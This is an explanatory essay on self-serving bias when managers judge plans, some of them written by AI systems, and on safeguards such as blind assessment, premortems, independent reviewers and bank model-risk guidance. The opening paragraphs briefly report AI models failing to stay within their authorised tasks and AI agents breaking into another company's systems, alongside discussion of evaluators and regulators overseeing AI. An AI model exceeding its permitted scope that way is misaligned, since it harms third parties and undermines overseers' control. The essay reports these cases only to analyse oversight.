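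It is also unclear which answer Anthropic would prefer. A high figure could impress investors, or support its chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that the industry should slow down. It could also bring regulation that the company would rather avoid. When decision makers get a bonus for opening shops, the direction of their bias is obvious. Here, someone who expected self-serving ratings could explain a high figure or a low one equally well, so the suspicion is hard to test.

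Amodei proposed a partial remedy the same month in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator can see failed tests and early drafts that a company would leave out of its published results. The company would find it easier to overrule her than to hide a bad result from her, so her influence depends largely on whether she can publish without permission and whether anyone has to act on her findings. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review by people with the authority to change how a model is used, and they expect banks to have it.

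On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, which gives auditing a legal basis that the accord lacks. In early October the pledges and the accord were still too recent for anyone to know what happens when an evaluator or auditor finds something that would delay a profitable release.

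OpenAI is one example of a company deciding against its own product. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorised tasks in tests run by OpenAI's own staff. The company was giving up income from a new flagship model while, according to Bloomberg, it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

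That is evidence that internal reviewers do not always give in to their employer's interest. It is weaker evidence that they resist it, because a delay may have been in OpenAI's interest by then. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and a further accident with a public model could have harmed it more than a delay.

### What such cases can show about motive

The Astra decision and the Medicare denials raise the same difficulty as the retail manager's acceptance gap, because what an organisation stood to gain does not establish why it acted. The publicly known cases are also a skewed sample, since parliaments and courts investigate schemes that went wrong, while hardly anyone hears of a profitable recommendation that a junior reviewer stopped. Notorious cases, however many there are, therefore cannot show how often a stake in the outcome corrupts an organisation's judgement.

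Documents can be better evidence of motive than outcomes. CVS's staff wrote that they were dropping a plan because of lost savings, so money was a reason for that decision, whatever they believed about the patients. Robodebt's investigators could compare a department's e-mails with its officials' testimony and conclude that one official knew the truth. But they were still inferring a state of mind from records, and an organisation whose staff are careful about what they write may look more innocent than it is.

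Comparing organisations with different stakes also helps. HHS OIG found that for-profit Medicare insurers were more likely than non-profit ones to refuse admission to a nursing facility. The Medicare Rights Center quotes it as suggesting that financial incentives "may be partially driving" the difference. Other causes are possible, as the two kinds of insurer may have different members and work with different hospitals. HHS OIG also found that the contractor naviHealth denied 14 per cent of requests, other contractors 9 per cent, and insurers that did the work themselves 11 per cent, so handing the decision to an outside firm does not in itself produce more denials.

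WISeR could have provided a much better test if CMS had randomly assigned vendors to receive either a share of averted spending or a flat fee per case. A panel of doctors with no stake could then have judged how many of any extra refusals were wrong.

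## Procedures that limit self-serving judgement

An organisation that cannot remove a manager's stake in the outcome can still control when she learns of that stake, what she writes down before she reads a plan, and who she must explain her decision to. Psychologists and economists have tested several such procedures, mostly on people who had no automated advisor.

### Judging before learning the stake

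The best-known test of this procedure did not involve advice. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of participants 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Participants stated what they thought was a fair settlement and predicted what a judge had awarded, earning $1 if their prediction was within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. Each pair was then split into motorcyclist and driver and had half an hour to settle while legal fees accumulated.

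Some participants learned their role before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their predictions. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) explains that the design relies on people finding it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. About 28 per cent of the pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of the pairs who learned them later. Everyone had the same stake during the negotiation, so the difference must have come from knowing that stake while reading.

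The benefit to a company is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who learned their role early were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They nevertheless consider the replication successful. In their data, the whole effect on settlement came from the extra weight that participants gave to legal arguments for their own side.

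The order of information also matters when people give advice. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues found that human advisors gave more biased recommendations if they learned which investment paid them a commission before comparing the investments. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia built a series of experiments on this finding in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility* (2023). Neither paper tested an automated advisor.

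In one experiment, advisors recommended one of two products to a client. Product A had a 60 per cent chance of paying the client $2. Product B was equally likely to be a good version, with an 80 per cent chance of paying $2, or a bad version, with a 40 per cent chance. The advisor saw one random draw from B and also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission. If the draw paid nothing, the probability that B was the good version fell from 50 to 25 per cent, and its chance of paying the client fell from 60 to 50 per cent. An advisor with a commission on B then had to choose between 15 cents for herself and an average of 20 cents more for her client.

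When the commission favoured one product and the draw favoured the other, advisors were more likely to recommend the better product if they had seen the draw before learning about the commission. When both favoured the same product, the order made no difference. A general tendency to trust first impressions would have appeared in both cases.

### Who accepts a voluntary safeguard

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also let advisors choose whether to see the draw or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45 per cent of a general online sample asked to see the draw first, as did 55 per cent of people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. Splits so close to half might mean that most people did not care, so the economists attached a cost to the choice. Thirty per cent of advisors were willing to pay to see the draw first, which limited their scope for self-deception, and 41 per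 cent were willing to pay to see the commission first. The experiments included 8,923 advisors in total.

The advisors who wanted to see the draw first also behaved more ethically in a separate task. If a company makes blind assessment optional, it will therefore attract the more scrupulous managers, and some of the others will take extra steps to avoid it.

A compulsory rule could still reduce self-serving judgement in people who would have refused to follow it. The experiment gave advisors their preferred order only 75 per cent of the time, so advisors who got the order they wanted could be compared with those who wanted the same order but did not get it. Advisors who wanted to see the commission first gave less self-serving recommendations if they had to look at the draw first. Those who wanted to see the draw first also needed that order to limit their bias. When both groups got their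 preferred order and faced a conflict of interest, advisors who had wanted to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely than the others to recommend the product that paid them. When neither group got its preferred order, the gap disappeared.

Whoever decides whether the rule is compulsory may also have a stake. In an earlier draft, *Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020) point out that company boards and public officials often help design the arrangements that govern them. In a further experiment in the published version, outsiders chose the order for the advisors, and were more likely to show them the draw first when the outsiders themselves would profit from good advice to the client. They apparently understood the effect of the order and used it to their own advantage.

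A retail manager who earns a bonus for opening shops knows she stands to gain before she sees any plan. Her company could still hide which sites would earn her the bonus, for example by sending her files on eight unnamed sites, half of them in another manager's region. But she might recognise some of the sites, and no published experiment appears to have tested this kind of blinding with a machine's plan.

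### Fixing the test in advance

Before opening the plan, the manager can also write down her own forecast and the conditions under which she would approve a plan. With the forecast on file, she can't later convince herself that she expected the plan's figures all along.

Some evidence suggests that people use AI advice better when they commit to an answer first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before relying on an AI's recommendation, including having them make their own decision before seeing it. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that lets its staff choose their software may lose the benefit. These participants also had no reason to want a particular recommendation.

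Conditions for approval matter because people can change their standards without noticing. Uhlmann and Cohen showed this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005), a hiring experiment that involved no advisor. Participants considered a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one streetwise and the other well educated. They tended to rate whichever quality the man had as more important for the job. When participants committed to criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. A manager who wants new shops could shift standards in a similar way when judging a plan, deciding that profit matters most if the plan forecasts a high profit, and market share if it doesn't.

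Medical research offers a large but less controlled example. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by one American institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 did. Treatments had also improved by then, making further gains harder to find, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

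A manager can write conditions so lenient that almost any plan would pass, such as allowing a shop ten years to pay back its cost. The company can avoid this by using the same conditions for every plan. It should also let the manager change a condition when something important emerges, provided that she records the original next to the new one and gives her reason.

### Comparing the plan with similar projects

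A manager can compare a recommended plan's figures with the results of similar projects. The formal version is reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. A forecaster collects finished projects of the same kind, calculates how far each one missed its estimate, and uses the spread of those misses to correct the new estimate.

British transport guidance adopted the method in 2004. It said that rail planners should add 40 per cent to their cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance. These corrections raised the basic estimate for a proposed Edinburgh tram line from £255 million to about £357 million and £400 million. The promoters had allowed about £320 million. In 2014 Edinburgh opened a single shortened line that had cost about £776 million. Its route differed from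 the proposal and prices had risen, but even the larger correction would probably have been far too small.

One bad miss does not discredit forecasting from comparable past cases. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that the method predicted the cost and duration of completed projects better than the standard project-management techniques they compared it with. In geopolitical forecasting tournaments, a short training course that taught this method among others made forecasts 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than those of untrained participants, though the forecasters had a stake only in being accurate and not in the outcome. In the closest evidence involving a machine, Fildes and colleagues took computer forecasts that demand planners had adjusted and improved them by correcting for past bias.

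A manager with a stake can still choose comparisons that favour the plan. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review their field study of pay talks in Pennsylvania, which found a self-serving bias in what teachers' unions and school boards considered fair. Asked which other districts were comparable to its own, each side tended to name districts that supported its case. Autor notes that the negotiators may have been speaking strategically and that the study was not an experiment. Either way, the manager should choose her comparison group when she sets her conditions, before she knows which group would favour the plan. Another risk is that planners who expect a 40 per cent correction will submit lower estimates.

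### Arguing against oneself

Comparing a plan with past projects shows how wrong it is likely to be, but not why. To find the reasons, the manager has to argue against the plan herself. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested this with the motorcycle case. They recruited 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grade in a negotiation class, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before they predicted the judge's award.

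| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The percentages represent nine pairs out of 26 and one pair out of 23, so the true effect could be much smaller. The instructions also told students that judges' rulings often disappoint people who overlook the weaknesses in their own case. Some students may have adjusted their predictions in response to this warning without thinking harder about the case. However, in the researchers' earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect on its own. Those people expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

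In a larger study, the list corrected one kind of judgement but not another. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) gave an updated version of the case to 468 law students acting as lawyers for one side or the other. The table shows how much higher the motorcyclist's lawyers set each figure than the driver's lawyers did.

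| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted award | $8,172 | −$3,065 |
| Fair settlement | $16,351 | $15,684 |

The gap in predictions was initially only marginally significant, and the small reversed gap could easily be chance. The gap in what the students considered fair hardly changed. In the earlier example of a warehouse on a flood plain, a list of weaknesses might therefore persuade the operations director to raise her estimate of the flood risk from 15 to 20 per cent. It would probably do less to change her view that it is fair to leave the neighbouring farms to bear their own losses.

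Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers tried a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases and could not reproduce the benefit. Those researchers suggested that people resist such exercises more when they have more invested in the result. If they are right, the method works worst for the people who most need it. A manager with a large bonus at stake is more like the practising lawyers than the students.

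Before approving a plan, a group can hold a premortem, in which the members imagine that the plan has already failed and each writes down why. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the technique, argues that it lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal, which could help when their boss wants the plan.

There is less evidence for premortems than their popularity suggests. Management articles often cite a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the claim that imagining an outcome as certain makes people 30 per cent better at identifying its causes. That research examined the reasons people gave but did not check whether they were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other forms of criticism did, such as listing arguments for and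 against it. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Neither study involved an automated advisor or gave participants a reason to want the plan.

A chatbot can write a premortem in seconds, but it will produce objections to any plan on request. The group should therefore list its own reasons the plan could fail first, then check any that the chatbot adds.

### Having to justify the decision

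Companies often try to control self-interest by making managers explain their decisions. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of experiments, most of which involved no machine, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that only some forms of accountability make people think more carefully. People are most self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people reached their decision than in the result.

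A manager who knows that her chief executive wants growth can satisfy him by recommending growth. If she doesn't know what he wants, she has to prepare for objections from either side, and some of these may change her mind.

Asking a decision maker for reasons after she has committed herself can do harm. She will now look foolish if she admits a mistake, so she searches for arguments that defend her choice, and each one she finds makes her surer. A form that asks a manager to justify an approval after she has signed it may have this effect. Simonson and Staw (1992) studied a related problem, people who keep putting money into a failing product they chose themselves. Participants invested less when they expected others to judge how they made their decisions instead of how the decisions turned out. Setting a minimum target in advance, below which they would change course, also helped.

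One study has examined something close to accountability with an automated advisor. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online participants to value a house they imagined they owned. Some were deciding whether to sell it (an operating decision). Others were stating its value on a loan application (a reporting decision), and they felt slightly more pressure to justify their figure. Everyone then saw a second estimate, always 6 per cent below their own, from either an algorithm or a human estate agent.

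When participants had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, they gave its estimate a weight of 0.53 if they were deciding whether to sell and 0.72 if they were applying for a loan. Someone who valued the house at $300,000 would receive an estimate of $282,000, and would lower her own figure by about $9,500 if she were deciding whether to sell and $13,000 if she were applying for a loan. Since most owners would prefer a high valuation, the accountability involved in applying for a loan seems to have made people more willing to accept unwelcome advice. But most of the difference disappeared when participants learned that 90 per cent of the algorithm's estimates were accurate, with weights of 0.65 for selling and 0.70 for the loan.

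The advice was never favourable, so the study cannot show whether accountability narrows the acceptance gap or just makes people give more weight to all machine advice. A follow-up experiment with 101 people gives some reason to suspect that it raises the weight of all machine advice. When Aghazadeh and colleagues told participants to be objective, 54 per cent chose the algorithm over the human agent, compared with 37 per cent of those told to be accurate. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If it is real, people value an algorithm partly because it makes them look impartial, so a manager who has to defend an expansion would have an extra reason to cite a machine that recommends it.

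### A checklist that starts with self-interest

Someone who receives a recommendation can check whether the people who made it took these precautions. In *Before You Make That Big Decision* (2011), Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Dan Lovallo and the consultant Olivier Sibony offer executives twelve questions for this purpose. The first is whether there is any reason to suspect the recommending team of errors motivated by self-interest. They put it first because such errors are always possible, and because they think people who deceive others have often deceived themselves too.

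The next two questions are whether the team has fallen in love with its proposal and whether any member disagreed. Later ones cover which alternatives the team considered, where its numbers came from, whether the main forecast is too optimistic and whether the worst case is bad enough. For these last two, the article recommends a comparison with similar projects and a premortem.

Little direct evidence supports the checklist. The article cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. But the study did not test the checklist's twelve questions. It also relied on the accounts of executives, who may remember a successful decision of theirs as more careful than it was.

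The first question needs some adjustment when a machine has written the plan. The executive should ask who chose the system, wrote its instructions, supplied its inputs and decided which of its answers to send her. Otherwise, if she is in a hurry, she might answer "no" because the machine has no financial stake in the plan. The article also assumes that the executive is separate from the team that made the recommendation. A manager who asks a chatbot for a plan and then approves it herself fills both roles, so she would have to question her own motives.

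### One expansion plan, step by step

Suppose the retail company asks its planning system where the manager should open shops next year. Before the system runs, the finance director tells her that a panel will ask how she reached her decision, but he does not share his own opinion. She assesses the unnamed site files, then records her own forecast that six new shops will cost 13 million and earn 2.2 million a year, paying back their cost in 5.9 years.

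The company has a standing rule that new shops must pay back their cost within five years, after it corrects their forecasts using the results of past openings. On average, its last 20 openings cost 20 per cent more than planned and earned 25 per cent less. The manager confirms in writing that these 20 are the right comparison. The system, which logs every run, then produces a plan for six shops. She reads its explanation of the sales forecast whether or not she likes the recommendation.

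| | Cost | Yearly profit | Payback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's forecast for six shops | 13 million | 2.2 million | 5.9 years |
| Machine's plan for six shops | 12 million | 3 million | 4.0 years |
| Machine's plan, corrected for past openings | 14.4 million | 2.25 million | 6.4 years |
| Four of the six shops, corrected | 9.6 million | 1.95 million | 4.9 years |

The plan looks excellent as written, but it fails once the manager adjusts it for the results of past openings. Without the condition on file, she could have argued, perhaps correctly, that this year's sites are better than the last 20.

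In the premortem, a colleague imagines that two of the shops have closed because they took their customers from the company's other new shops nearby. The manager checks the plan and finds that it counts many shoppers twice. The two shops would cost 4 million and add only 0.4 million to yearly profit. Without them, the plan just passes. The correction may be a little harsh on the remaining four, because some past openings probably also lost profit to overlapping shops.

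The revised plan also deserves some suspicion. Its payback of 4.9 years is very close to the limit, and the manager had a reason to keep dropping shops until the rest passed, much as the loan officers kept changing entries until an application passed. She still earns a bonus on four shops, so someone who earns nothing from them should check how she arrived at the plan. That person can see in the log whether she tried other combinations first, and can ask her colleagues to confirm that the overlap came up in the premortem before anyone recalculated the payback.

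## Separate reviewers, pay and legal rules

The retail company's last safeguard was a reviewer who earned nothing from the new shops. Banks have long used such reviewers, and one bank's records show how much difference they can make.

### Salaried reviewers at a European bank

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) studied 76,372 home loan applications at a major European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. Loan officers met the customers, entered their details and earned more by lending more. Risk managers worked in a single city, never spoke to borrowers and drew a fixed salary. If too many loans defaulted, people at the bank blamed the risk managers.

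The bank's software rated each borrower from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and compared the loan with the value of the property to determine which applications needed a second opinion. If both figures looked safe, the loan officer could approve the loan alone. Otherwise, a risk manager read the documents, questioned the officer by phone or e-mail and made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

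One applicant already owned a flat that he rented out. The income figure in his application included the rent twice, plus payments for heating and utilities that he would not keep. The risk manager corrected the income and refused the loan. In another case, a couple aged 30 with temporary jobs and no savings wanted to borrow 500,000 euros. The risk manager asked for their CVs, saw top grades from good universities, and approved the loan.

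Risk managers approved about 80 per cent of the applications they reviewed. A reviewer who is blamed for defaults and earns nothing from lending is safest refusing every application, so the bank had an understanding with the risk managers that they would approve a certain share.

### Separating the effect of review from the borrowers

Within two years, 3.18 per cent of the loans reviewed by a risk manager had defaulted, compared with 2.81 per cent of unreviewed loans. The bank sent the riskier applications for review, so this difference is weak evidence of how the reviewers affected defaults. Berg therefore compared reviewed and unreviewed loans with neighbouring ratings.

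He could also use a rule change in May 2009. Before then, risk managers reviewed only loans larger than the value of the property. Afterwards, they also reviewed some smaller loans to borrowers with poor ratings. The table shows loans worth between 90 and 100 per cent of the property's value.

| Borrower's rating | Reviewed? | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
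| 5 | Never | 9.36% | 4.36% |
| 6 | From May 2009 | 14.15% | 2.54% |
| 7 | From May 2009 | 17.44% | 3.46% |
| 8 | From May 2009 | 15.97% | 4.84% |

Defaults fell for everyone as the economy recovered, but they fell proportionally more at rating 6 than at rating 5. Had the two fallen in the same proportion, the later default rate at rating 6 would have been about 6.6 per cent instead of 2.54 per cent. After the change, borrowers whom the software rated 6 defaulted less often than the supposedly safer borrowers it rated 5.

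Across all the loans, the odds of default fell by almost 60 per cent more in the newly reviewed categories than in the others. Defaults in those categories had not been falling faster beforehand, and the drop came abruptly around May 2009. Berg also compared neighbouring ratings and found a similar reduction, about 2.8 percentage points from a base of 4.36 per cent. The published version, *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg, 2015), also reports that review cut default rates by more than half.

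Loan officers could have distorted the comparison by changing the data they entered, as Berg and colleagues found officers doing in consumer lending. Suppose an officer expects a risk manager to refuse a weak borrower rated 6, so he understates the borrower's debts until the software gives a rating of 5, which needs no review. If many officers did this, the worst borrowers would move into the unreviewed group. Review would then appear to prevent defaults even if the risk managers approved every file they saw.

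The bank had kept each officer's first entries, so Berg calculated the rating those entries would have produced and used it to predict which loans should have gone to review. This prevented an officer's later changes from moving a borrower between comparison groups. The estimated effect fell only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points (these estimates come from a slightly different statistical model).

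This correction misses officers who work out false figures on paper before typing anything. Experienced officers are probably better at that, so if these hidden changes explained the result, review should have seemed more effective for their loans. But Berg found about the same effect for experienced and inexperienced officers.

### Why the review worked

Berg attributes the improvement to the reviewers' different incentives. He found that it was no larger for inexperienced officers, as it should have been if the reviewers were merely making up for inexperience. It was also no larger for long-standing customers, so the reviewers don't seem to have been correcting officers' loyalty to them.

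These comparisons leave some doubt because they vary the loan officer but not the reviewer. A risk manager who reads difficult applications every day may notice things that even an experienced loan officer misses. The bank never had the files reviewed by a second loan officer paid by volume, which would have shown how much a second look helps when the incentive stays the same.

In slides for a talk in Chicago, Berg compared risk managers to the devil's advocate, the Catholic Church official who argued against candidates for sainthood. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had a different task, and the Church rarely had to reject a candidate because his presence was enough to enforce proper behaviour. If risk managers work the same way, some of their benefit comes from discouraging officers from proposing bad loans, and a bank that judges its reviewers by how many loans they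 refuse will undervalue them.

### The argument for opposed goals

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole set out the theory behind such arrangements in *Advocates* (1999), a mathematical model of organisations without automated advisors. In the model, an organisation needs evidence both for and against a plan, but often cannot see how hard anyone has looked for it. The organisation can only reward people according to the decision that follows.

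Suppose the warehouse company asks one analyst to look for evidence on both sides. Each search takes effort she values at 10 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding something. If she finds evidence on only one side, the company builds or abandons the warehouse accordingly and pays her. If she finds evidence on both sides, or none at all, the company postpones the decision and pays her nothing.

Searching on one side gives her a 40 per cent chance of being paid. Searching on both raises it only to 48 per cent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because what she finds on one side can cancel out what she finds on the other. The extra 8 percentage points are worth at least 10 to her only if the payment is at least 125.

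If the company instead hires one analyst to argue for the warehouse and another to argue against it, each wins 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.6), and a payment of about 42 is enough to make each search. On average the company pays 60 for the single analyst and 20 for the pair.

The single analyst also has a reason to hide evidence. Once she has evidence for the warehouse, she would lose the payment if she also reported evidence against it. An advocate for the warehouse would hide that evidence too, but her opponent would be looking for it. Having an opponent helps only if the opponent can find the evidence. Risk managers at Berg's bank could check a payslip, but they had to trust the loan officer's account of anything not in the documents.

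### How control can backfire

Supervision may make people less willing to do a good job. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had participants decide how much of their own money to give a second person, who received double the amount. The second person could first require them to give a small minimum. Many participants gave less when he did this than when he left the choice to them, and on average he earned less by doing it. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment several times (*Hidden costs of control*, 2012). They found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to outweigh the benefit of control.

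Loan officers may also inflate ratings because they expect a reviewer to correct them, as Brown and colleagues found in small-business lending. This does harm even when reviewers recognize the inflation. If reviewers lower every proposed rating by a notch, a customer whose officer reported honestly gets a worse rating than she deserves, and her officer learns to inflate the next one.

Berg's results suggest that these drawbacks did not cancel out the benefit at the bank he studied, at least as measured by defaults. But the default rate does not count the good customers the bank turned away.

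### What review costs

Suppose review reduces a bank's lending from 100 loans to 80 and its default rate from 4 to 2 per cent. On average, the bank then makes 78.4 good loans instead of 96, and 1.6 bad ones instead of 4. It avoids 2.4 defaults but gives up 17.6 good loans, so review is profitable only if a default costs more than about 7.3 times the profit on a good loan (17.6 ÷ 2.4). The reviewer's salary raises that threshold.

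Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on how risky the loans were to begin with. In each row of the table, review halves the default rate and cuts lending from 100 loans to 80.

| Default rate without and with review | Good loans lost | Defaults avoided | Review pays if a default costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% → 1% | 18.8 | 1.2 | 15.7 times the profit on a good loan |
| 4% → 2% | 17.6 | 2.4 | 7.3 times |
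| 10% → 5% | 14.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 times |

A bank therefore gains more by reviewing only its riskier applications, as Berg's bank did.

Berg roughly estimated whether the refused loans would have lost money. He assumed that review removed a third of the loans and cut the default rate from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If so, 10 per cent of the refused loans would have defaulted over two years, since two-thirds at 2.5 per cent and one-third at 10 per cent average 5. The paper gives 15 per cent, which would follow if review had removed a fifth of the loans instead of a third. Risk managers refused about a fifth of applications.

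The bank expected to recover about 69 per cent of a reviewed loan if it defaulted. If 10 per cent of the refused loans had defaulted over two years, the bank would have lost about 1.5 per cent of their value a year, compared with a typical profit margin of about 1 per cent. If 15 per cent had defaulted, it would have lost about 2.3 per cent a year. Refusing the loans was probably right in both cases, but only narrowly at the 10 per cent default rate.

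### Recusal, audit, rotation and later pay

A company can also ask anyone with a stake in a decision to withdraw from it (recusal), hire an outside auditor, move staff between jobs, or tie pay to how decisions turn out.

Outside auditors often depend on the firms they audit. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the result does not show which one mattered most.

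Rotation helps with a different problem, people's reluctance to report that their own past decisions were mistakes. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), Andrew Hertzberg, José Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank that regularly reassigned its loan officers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports were more accurate and contained more bad news. Admitting a problem damaged an officer's career less than having a successor discover it.

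Pay that depends on later results gives a decision maker a stake in accuracy, but results also depend on luck. Suppose a careful officer's loans default 4 per cent of the time and a careless officer's 6 per cent, and each makes 50 loans. The careful officer will average two defaults. The careless officer still has a 42 per cent chance of two or fewer defaults, so the company will often pay her just as well. Delaying pay until results are known can also reduce effort, as it did in the Indian experiment with loan officers.

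None of these studies involved an automated advisor. The arrangements can fail in two ways that matter when a machine writes the plan.

| Arrangement | If the reviewer depends on the person who gains | If the reviewer uses the same system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recusal | A deputy who needs her good opinion approves what she would have approved | The deputy reads a plan based on instructions she wrote before withdrawing |
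| Outside audit | The auditor wants next year's contract | The auditor runs the system again and treats the same answer as confirmation |
| Rotation | The successor has the same boss and the same targets | The successor inherits the saved inputs and settings |
| Pay for later results | She influences how the company measures success | The system's updated forecast counts as the result |

Suppose the planning system passes one bad plan in five, and a reviewer's own method has the same error rate. If their errors are independent, 4 per cent of bad plans pass both checks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent do. A reviewer who reruns the same system with the same inputs and gets the same answer stops none of the bad plans it passed. The risk manager was able to notice the double-counted rent because he read the applicant's documents.

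### Effective challenge in American banks

American bank supervisors described the danger of self-interested users more clearly than most regulators. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, usually called SR 11-7, on models that banks use for decisions such as lending and pricing.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centers on effective challenge, which is review by people with the authority to change how a model is used. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers must understand a model to find its faults and need influence to get them fixed. Good incentives come partly from separating reviewers from the people who build the model, and partly from how the bank pays them. Reviewers should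 generally have no stake in whether a model passes.

The agencies welcomed questions from the business managers who use a model's results, but warned that these managers are "less likely to challenge an outcome that results in an advantage for them". They also said that managers tend to question only the parts of a model that affect their own pay or performance, and may think a model is sound simply because its results look good for the bank. Banks were therefore supposed to consider a manager's motives and to seek criticism from people outside the manager's business line.

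This describes the acceptance gap almost exactly, but the guidance gave banks a poor way to measure it. The agencies told banks to track overrides and to treat a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the model needs revision. The retail manager whose overrides were all correct would have an excellent record by this measure, so banks would also need to check a random sample of the recommendations managers accept.

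On 17 April 2026 the agencies, jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They kept effective challenge and its requirements of expertise, independence and standing in the organisation. They also mention conflicts of interest, giving the example of departments that build and test models. They still welcome questions from business managers, but they removed the warning about managers who benefit from a result.

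The new guidance is also narrower and weaker. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple rule-based software. They will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act if poor control of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the guidance, confirms that the guidance does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and announces a future public request for information on banks' use of both.

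Supervisors have since begun to examine those systems. By October, they were asking banks how they monitor AI agents and whether people remain involved in important decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for examiners assessing generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with a recent presidential order. OCC (2026) tells examiners to focus more on the consequences of failure or misuse, and on how much a system can do without a person, than on how sophisticated it is. The framework covers sixteen topics, including independent challenge.

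The OCC's supervisory framework for AI in banking creates no new duties. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework's questions for high-stakes uses include whether the people overseeing a system have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A lending director might have all three and still approve a bad loan because her bonus depends on it.

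As of late 2026, the guidance for conventional scoring models at large American banks still calls for independent reviewers, but it no longer includes a warning to be wary of people who profit from a model's output. Examiners have a framework for chatbots at national banks, but the banks are not expected to use it themselves. Neither the guidance nor the framework applies to a retailer or a warehouse company.

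### Automated valuations of homes

An American rule on automated property valuations directly addresses conflicts of interest. Lenders use valuation models to estimate what a house is worth, often without sending anyone to see it. A high estimate makes a loan look safer, so it suits a borrower who wants the money and a loan officer who earns a commission.

Six federal agencies issued the rule in 2024, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It applies to mortgage lenders and firms that package mortgages for investors when they use a model to value someone's main home for certain lending or packaging decisions. They must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, test random samples, and comply with laws against discrimination.

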